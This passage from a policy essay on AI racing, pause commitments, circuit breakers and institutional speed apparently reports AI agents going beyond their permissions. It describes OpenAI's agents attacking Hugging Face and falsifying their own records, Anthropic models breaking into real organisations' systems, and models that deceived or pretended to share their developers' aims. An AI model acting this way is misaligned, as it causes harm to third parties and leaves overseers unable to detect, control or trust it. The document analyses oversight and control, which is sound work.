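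Information about a rival's ability also affects a company differently from information about its caution. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a competitor is close behind, and a reason to stop if it learns that the competitor has stopped. The model leaves out the second effect because its teams can't see one another's safety levels and respond to them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

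Anthropic had to decide in practice how far its own caution should depend on its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted largely of *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. If a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. It committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time.

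Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

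The new policy does not promise a delay when a competitor is both close and careless. It also sets a high bar for "highly capable". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the term refers to a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

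Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It had expected the danger thresholds to produce agreement about risk, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials with real participants took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The post cites a RAND report that described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

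The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Anthropic made a larger change in 2026. It used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it is well ahead.

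Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise. A real pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, in a way that a published report can't. On balance, Williams and Freund still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit this, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder.

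Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its competitors would carry on and are less careful, but every competitor can use the same reasoning. If each company promises to stop only once it is far ahead or the others are already safe, closely matched companies may never stop, though all would prefer to. The promise to match careful competitors is more useful, because companies that all made it could become safer together. But each would need strong evidence about the others, which Schelling's homeowner does not have about the burglar.

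The policy doesn't force Anthropic to race, either. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November it used that freedom to delay training its next model.

### When moving first stops paying

The case for acting early is weaker when coming second is less harmful. In the waiting example, second place was worth −60, and acting was better once the rival's chance of moving first exceeded 40%. If second place were worth 0, that chance would have to exceed 80%. If it were worth 12 or more, the government would do at least as well by waiting, even if the rival were certain to move first.

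People disagree about how bad it would be to come second in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such small leads suggest that followers catch up easily. But an intelligence explosion could make small leads matter more. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the usual pace.

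A follower may also slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. For example, they train on the output of American models and adopt methods that American companies have proved. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it. Waiting would therefore slow the rival, whose rate of progress was fixed in the example. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

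Some resources are harder to share, such as those in space that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions. If whoever arrives first can keep what they claim, latecomers may find nothing left to claim, and a treaty on ownership would be more useful than advice to be patient.

Preemption also becomes pointless when each side can see the other holding back. Anthropic's delay in November is a poor example of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the papers for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A competitor might want firmer proof before risking its own position. An inspector inside the company could provide that proof, but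 might also reveal how far ahead the company was, which in Armstrong's model can make the race more dangerous. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a company is keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

The risk of a disaster that would hit everyone gives all sides a reason to wait, but that reason may not be enough. In a model by Armstrong and his colleagues, every team loses equally in a disaster, yet teams still cut corners because each would rather take the risk itself than see a rival win. A company may also believe that it is safer than the others and so see going first as a way to protect everyone.

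That belief justifies going first only if winning stops the others. Suppose two companies each have an independent 40% chance of causing a global disaster. If the first to finish prevents the second from finishing, the total risk is 40%. If the second continues, the risk is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, no matter which company finishes first. No AI release so far has stopped competitors from releasing their own. A superintelligent system might be able to, but its owner would then have the kind of power that, according to MAIM, other states would attack.

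Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the worry about rivals manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, Anthropic keeps building because of its rivals, and a larger lead or better inspection could change its course. Otherwise, it would keep building even with no one to race against.

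## Can institutions be made fast enough?

Institutions can respond much faster in some cases, mostly by deciding in advance what to do. AI can also shorten the analysis behind a decision, but it saves less time than its speed suggests, because much of the delay in government comes from other steps. Machines that act without waiting for a person are fast enough for almost any emergency, but people may not understand what the machines did until the emergency is over.

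### How stock exchanges decide in advance

In October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Stock exchanges then adopted *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. The current rules depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists three thresholds.

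| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

*Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that trading stopped less than five minutes after the opening on 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. No official had to work out whether sellers were panicking or had good reasons. Trading stopped in the same way three more times that month. Prices kept falling between the halts, but a halt is meant only to give traders fifteen minutes to find out what is going on.

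Circuit breakers operate under unusually favourable conditions. Everyone can see the index, so nobody can argue about whether it has fallen 7%. The exchanges halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses business to a rival by stopping. An unnecessary halt delays trading by only 15 minutes.

A badly chosen threshold can still do harm. At the start of 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. It closed the market on a Monday and again that Thursday, after less than half an hour of trading. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would trap sellers until the next day, so they had a reason to rush. The regulator denied that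 the breaker was the main cause of the slump, but it agreed that the harm outweighed the benefit and suspended the rule from that Friday.

Chinese regulators discovered their mistake within four trading days and could drop the rule overnight. A rule about dangerous AI might go years without a real test, and a government that had set the threshold wrongly might find out only during an emergency.

### If-then commitments for AI

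An if-then commitment for AI works like a circuit breaker, but the trigger is a dangerous ability instead of a fall in prices. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model that could guide a person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He specifies that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have a chance of success above about 10%.

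If a model reaches that point, its developer must make sure that determined users reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. If it can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep a copy.

People who disagree about the future can support the same commitment, because those who think such a model is a year away get a promise of protection and those who think it will never exist agree to little more than some testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a broader proposal for a blueprint that would match candidate policies to possible conditions, including harms that have already happened. This would ease the evidence dilemma a little, because legislators could argue about what evidence would be enough before they had it.

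Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is hard. The most direct experiment would ask novices to build a weapon, which nobody should do. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with harmless materials, which take a long time, or quiz the model, which is quick. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show whether it is close. Anthropic had this difficulty with its biology tests.

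Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when tests show that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. The faster AI improves, the earlier that warning has to come. If the ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to build, it will double three times in that year, so work has to start when models have only an eighth of the dangerous level. Many people would find a warning at that stage unconvincing.

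If-then commitments also require someone to foresee the danger. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, though he expects some precautions, such as protecting models from theft, to help against many of them. He thinks commitments suit a few large disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. If the quality of public debate declined slowly, for example, no single incident would be an obvious trigger.

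### Disputed triggers and broken promises

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance will look modest, so people will never agree that something serious has begun.

The share of work that AI has automated is harder to measure than a stock index. Suppose a laboratory has 100 jobs to do, of which 80 take a person half an hour each and 20 take six hours each. An AI system that can do all the short jobs and none of the long ones has automated 80% of the jobs but only 25% of the working hours.

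OpenAI's success rates for its own agents leave just as much room for argument. By October 2026, the agents succeeded at almost 50% of research jobs that take two to four hours, well under 50% of longer ones, and more than 50% of jobs monitoring training runs. Researchers also take on new work when AI takes over their old work, so they may be as busy as ever when the trigger should go off.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause. A sceptic could reply that the first examples of such behaviour did little damage, so the commitment would have required a pause too soon. The conditions would have to be much more precise to settle that argument.

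Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that even with a rule in place, people still have to define the trigger, measure it and confirm that a company has reached it. A company that does all three can judge in its own favour. The researchers want an independent supervisor to confirm whether the conditions have been met, keep the raw records and publish any decision to override the rule.

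Promises are also easiest to make when keeping them requires no sacrifice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, partly because competitors might not stop. Karnofsky had recommended that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for that situation, and he did not expect them to restrain companies for long. Legal contracts have a similar weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a laboratory facing an order that could waste years of work to withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad.

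They suggest any binding power to stop training should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, as many treaties do. This would give each laboratory some of the protection traders get when an exchange halts all trading at once, but it wouldn't restrain laboratories that never sign. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes if-then commitments between powerful states and includes the objection that these states would be racing to the brink and hoping to stop there.

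### Expiry dates and soft law

Some decisions remain in force long after the reasons for them have gone. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that the US government had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Sunset clauses are one remedy, though they had mixed results in the Patriot Act.

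Frequent reviews take up time that legislators may not have. If a parliament has 100 technology laws that each expire after five years, it has to review 20 a year. To keep up with technology that moves ten times faster, it would have to shorten the period to six months and review 200 a year. It would probably renew most of them with little thought. Expiry dates are more useful when legislators reserve them for powers they granted in a hurry.

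Governments can also avoid the slowest procedures by using *soft law*, meaning measures that courts can't directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance. Gary Marchant argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that these measures are quicker to write and easier to abandon if they fail. Fifteen years earlier, he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but by 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

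Soft law works best when someone outside the legislature can punish those who ignore it. Leading scientific journals, for example, will publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore guidelines, and courts may hold such companies liable for any damage that results.

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they were carried out as promised. Marchant thinks guidelines work better when companies gain from following them, for instance because doing so makes their products compatible. He thinks this is harder to achieve with AI because some guidelines would reduce profits.

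Thierer is enthusiastic about soft law, but he thinks that probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic harms, including the dangers that matter most here, can justify formal restrictions and perhaps bans. Soft law therefore works well for giving hospitals early guidance on AI, but not for stopping a company from training a dangerous model that it expects to be very profitable.

### The parts of a decision that AI cannot speed up

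In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job does little for the whole if the rest stays slow. If a fraction p of the job goes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose, as an invented example, that analysis takes 60% of the time needed to make a law, and hearings and votes take the other 40%. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the whole process would run 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. Even if the analysis took no time, the process would run only 1/0.4, or 2.5, times faster. With those shares, the AI Act would have taken about 18 months from proposal to entry into force with the tenfold speedup, and 15.6 months with instant analysis, instead of 39.

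| Analysis | Hearings and votes | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No faster | 2.2 times faster |
| Instant | No faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 3.8 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |

Once AI has made the analysis ten times faster, halving the time for hearings and votes would speed up lawmaking far more than any further improvement in the AI. But some delays protect people, including those for hearings and votes, so a government can't shorten them as freely as it can shorten report writing. If technology moved ten times faster and lawmaking 2.2 times faster, lawmakers could give each new development only about a fifth of the attention it gets now.

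The formula assumes that each stage starts only when the last one has finished. Overlapping the stages would save more time, as it did in the vaccine trials. The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, which is doubtful. If companies and campaigners use AI to send regulators ten times as many detailed comments, officials who read ten times faster will take as long as before to read them all.

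### Do people decide better with AI advice?

Experiments with AI advice give some reason for optimism about forecasting. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People with an advanced assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker assistant that offered no predictions. One version of the advanced assistant helped even though the researchers had designed it to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. This may be because talking through a question is useful even when the advice is flawed.

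AI systems can also forecast on their own. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model on its test, ForecastBench, was still less accurate than "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Such tests use questions with clear answers that arrive soon. A minister might reasonably trust a model with a good record on these tests to answer similar questions, but would have much less reason to trust its judgment about what legal status digital minds should have.

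AI may also help groups reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that read the opinions of small British groups on political questions, drafted a statement for each group, and revised it in response to the group's criticism. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. A mediator that can work with thousands of groups at once could make public consultation much quicker. But the experiment measured agreement rather than the quality of the decision, and a group can agree on something false.

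AI's ability to persuade people could be useful or harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A government or company could try the same technique to spread falsehoods. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know about this risk may become too stubborn to accept good advice.

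People who rely on a machine often fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so their expertise protected them only partly.

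In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, while adding people tended to worsen them when the AI was better.

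These experiments used older systems than those available at the end of 2026. Better systems would make fewer mistakes, so following them would be safer on average, but people might also become less watchful. Hurried officials, who already gather less information, would probably check even less. If human review of a better system makes decisions slower and worse, governments will be tempted to drop the review.

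### Leaving the hard problems to superintelligence

Some people see little point in making institutions faster now. They argue that if superintelligent AI has harmful aims and takes control, space law and the rights of digital minds will hardly matter. If its aims are good, it can solve those problems better than anyone today. They conclude that the only problem people need to work on beforehand is *alignment*, which means getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend.

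MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They agree that searching by hand for new drugs is less worthwhile if AI will soon search much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they don't think the argument applies to problems that arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, an ambitious politician or company head might use fairly capable AI to seize control of a country. Others could not rely on a later superintelligence to undo this, because the same person would probably control it.

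Other problems may come late but have to be settled early. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a new one could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Institutions take years to set up, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject. Negotiators would also need time to build trust, even with very good advice.

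Agreements to share power are easier to make while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they have at least a 20% chance of ending up in control of everything. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If a share x is worth √x, so that each extra bit is worth less than the one before, the guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

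That argument is right about when countries would want a deal, but the deal still has to hold after one side wins. The other side would have little assurance that the winner would keep its promises, which is the same commitment problem that can lead to war when power shifts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help make such promises binding, but nobody can count on that yet.

Officials must also be able and willing to use the advice. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments can change their security and purchasing rules and train staff before an emergency, which would be much easier than doing so during one. Willingness may be harder to change. Leaders already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared opinions, so they might also choose an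 AI adviser that flatters them.

The value of this preparation depends largely on how long the gap is between AI that can cause serious trouble and AI that can reliably help to govern. If the gap were a few weeks, most of the preparation would be wasted. The attack on Hugging Face happened months before anyone had an AI system that could be trusted to oversee others without human checks, so some problems have arrived before that help.

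### Five seconds in Chicago

Letting machines act on their own removes the human delay, and financial firms did this long ago. On 6 May 2010 an automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 for a large investor. According to the official findings quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), it sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, as prices fell rapidly before 2:45 p.m. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, so there was a lot of trading but few buyers kept them. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

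At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. No official could have studied the market and made that decision in time, but people at the exchange had already made it when they wrote the rule. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered. Its first threshold was then a 10% fall, according to the SEC.

Other automatic pauses made the crash worse. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, buyers for individual shares disappeared, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. The futures exchange had paused trading for everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return. Because these firms stopped separately, each one that stopped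 left the others with fewer people to trade with.

Regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report attributed the crash to the large sale, not to market manipulation. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

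Regulators responded with more rules that work at machine speed. If a share's price reaches the edge of a set band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share now stops for five minutes. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called such measures "deep breath mechanisms".

### Time to intervene

No equivalent rule stopped OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only a week after it ended. No person had directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations scientific panel, report that engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs, even though it had full access to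 its own systems.

Anthropic also discovered its problems after the fact. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

*Who Can Say No?* defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit what follows in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents throughout the attack, but by this definition it lacked control because the people in charge did not know what was happening.

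An overseer can have enough time and still not use its full powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are concerned about what they call "review debt", which grows when developers start on the next model before anyone has resolved important questions about the last. If a laboratory finishes a model every four months and a single team needs five months to review each one, the team finishes reviewing the first model five months after it is ready and the third seven months after it is ready. If the laboratory speeds up to one model every two months, the third review ends 11 months after that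 model is ready, by which time the laboratory has finished five more.

More reviewers would help, and so might AI that does part of the checking. The two published times could not prove that a model was safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. Companies would also have reasons to start one clock late or stop the other early. The proposal is still useful because it would show outsiders whether checking was falling behind. A laboratory could also start publishing the figures without waiting for its competitors. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

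When a system acts faster than a person can respond, the last real chance to control it is the decision to let it run. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore treat that decision as irreversible and require two people to approve it. They would also give every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, no more access than that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what each agent did, because OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records.

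Whether a machine should act without human approval depends mainly on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose only 1 in 100 alarms is real, as in the earlier example of a nuclear warning. An automatic response is worthwhile on average if the damage it prevents in the one real case exceeds the harm it does in the 99 false ones. A five-second pause in trading can easily meet that test. Cutting a hospital off from the internet might meet it, if the hospital has rehearsed working without a connection. An automatic missile launch could not, because it would almost certainly start a war over a false alarm.

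## Would slower development be safer, and can it be achieved?

The alternative to speeding up institutions is slowing down the technology. That would probably make AI less dangerous if developers used the extra time to learn how to control it. But delay isn't always safer, because a society may also face dangers that grow the longer it waits. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training for a few weeks at a time, but no group of companies or countries has yet slowed down together.

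### Dangers that grow with time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, two hostile countries with nuclear missiles on alert run some risk of accidental war every year. A *step risk* comes from making a particular transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI, and remains however long people wait before making it. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

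The best argument against slowing down is based on state risk. If advanced AI could end such a risk, perhaps by producing vaccines fast enough to stop any pandemic, each year of delay would add a year of exposure. Waiting also wouldn't remove the step risk of AI unless people used the time to make the step safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell built an economic model around this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Each level of technology brings some chance per year of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The danger that a society faces at each level is roughly

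danger per year at that level × years spent there.

A society that develops ten times faster spends a tenth as long at each level of technology, so it faces a tenth of the total danger. Stopping can be the worst choice, because a society that stayed for 500 years at a level with a 1% chance of destruction each year would have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

People in the model also spend more on safety as they get richer. Suppose a person who consumes C has welfare of 1 − 1/C. Giving up a tenth of that consumption lowers welfare by 0.011 if C is 10, but by only 0.0011 if C is 100, and the richer person has a better life to protect. The yearly danger can therefore rise at first, as technology becomes more powerful, and fall later, as people spend more on safety. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

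These results depend on three strong assumptions. The first is that the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is, not on how fast it is changing. The second is that safety spending works well enough to outweigh the new dangers. The third is that someone sets that spending wisely for the whole world and adjusts it immediately, which leaves out the pacing problem. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad enough policy, or danger that comes from acceleration itself, could reverse their conclusion. For example, if moving ten times faster makes each year more than ten times as dangerous, a society is safer going slowly.

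### Ten transitions in a century or a decade

Suppose a society has to make ten dangerous transitions and faces a background danger of 1% a year in the meantime. If it takes 100 years and each transition carries a 1% risk, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99^100 × 0.99^10, or 67%.

If it hurries through them in ten years, each transition might carry a 5% risk because people have less time to prepare. The chance of disaster is then

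1 − 0.99^10 × 0.95^10, or 46%.

The hurried society is safer overall because it avoids 90 years of background danger, even though each of its transitions is five times as dangerous. It would no longer be safer if each rushed transition carried a risk of more than about 9.6%.

This calculation assumes that the background danger disappears after the tenth transition. If the danger continues, the hurried society faces it for the other 90 years of the century, and its total risk rises to 78%.

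The result also changes if technology creates the background danger. Each transition might leave behind a threat, such as a new kind of weapon, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the danger in every later year. Or the danger might come from the pace of change, so that moving ten times faster raises it from 1% to 10% a year.

| Background danger | Slow: 100 years, 1% per transition | Fast: 10 years, 5% per transition |
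|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, ending after the tenth transition | 67% | 46% |
| 1% a year for the whole century | 67% | 78% |
| None at first, then 0.1 points a year more after each transition | 42% | 77% |
| Proportional to the pace of change, ending after the tenth transition | 67% | 79% |

*The two middle rows count the risk over 100 years for both societies. A transition comes at the end of each decade in the slow society and each year in the fast one.*

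If each transition leaves a lasting threat, the fast society does worse even when rushing does not make the transitions themselves riskier. Its chance of disaster would still be 65%, because it reaches the dangerous weapons sooner and lives with them for longer. In this example, faster development is safer only if the background danger does not come from technology and the last transition ends that danger.

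Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) suggest that this condition is mostly not met. He put the chance that a natural event such as an asteroid or a supervolcano destroys humanity's future within a century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in ten for AI. These are one philosopher's judgements, and they leave out disasters from which humanity would recover. But if they are roughly right, most of the risk comes from new or future technologies, and developing those technologies faster is a poor way to reduce the older risks.

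### What a delay would lose

Slowing AI development would delay its benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before it became curable. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

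That is a terrible loss, but a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people would take nearly 1,400 times as many lives. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so we can't use this comparison to decide whether a particular delay is worthwhile. But it shows that someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of research could remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay.

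A careful developer may also lose ground to a less careful one, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic had planned to start training its next model in November.

Progress might also be faster after a delay, because computing power would accumulate in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these trends multiply effective computing power about 11-fold a year, or three and a half doublings.

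If companies stopped all training and research for a year but kept installing chips, they would restart with 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75, times as much computing power, which is almost two of those doublings. The stop would set AI back by only about five and a half months instead of 12, and the rest of the missed progress could arrive quickly after the restart.

Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, which would reduce this effect. But they have already committed to a great deal of hardware. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend years into the future.

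Similar reasoning leads some people to want the acceleration to start earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a short wait followed by a slow acceleration would be safest, partly because there would be less spare computing power at the start. Suppose AI matches human researchers when the world's chips can run 100,000 copies of it. If the same software came three years later, with hardware growing 3.75-fold a year, the chips could run more than five million copies on the first day. Starting earlier would therefore lower the acceleration's peak speed and give people longer to get used to AI while it was only moderately powerful.

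An earlier start would also leave less time to prepare. It would lower the peak only if it didn't cause companies to build up computing power faster, and impressive AI has so far encouraged them to do so. The proposal is more convincing when combined with a limit on hardware than as a reason for a company to hurry.

### What developers would do with the time

Extra time is valuable only if people learn something from it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them would have revealed little about more dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

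NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he proposes for the time. Companies would fix weaknesses in how they monitor and contain their models, improve alignment, work on *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model), and develop tests that a model can't evade. Fixing a known security flaw is ordinary engineering, and many such repairs may take only a few weeks. Alignment and interpretability are research problems, and nobody knows whether a year or two would solve them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing alignment under stress, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

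That uncertainty is a reason to make a delay depend on results instead of fixing its length in advance. Amodei favours checkpoints, a kind of if-then commitment. Once a model reached a certain ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. If the evidence never came, a strict checkpoint would become an indefinite stop, which Amodei opposes. thezvi objects that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but never explains how he would find that out.

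### The letter, the essay and the replies

In July 2026, technology workers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 people signed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that the attack on Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's models prompted the letter.

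In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

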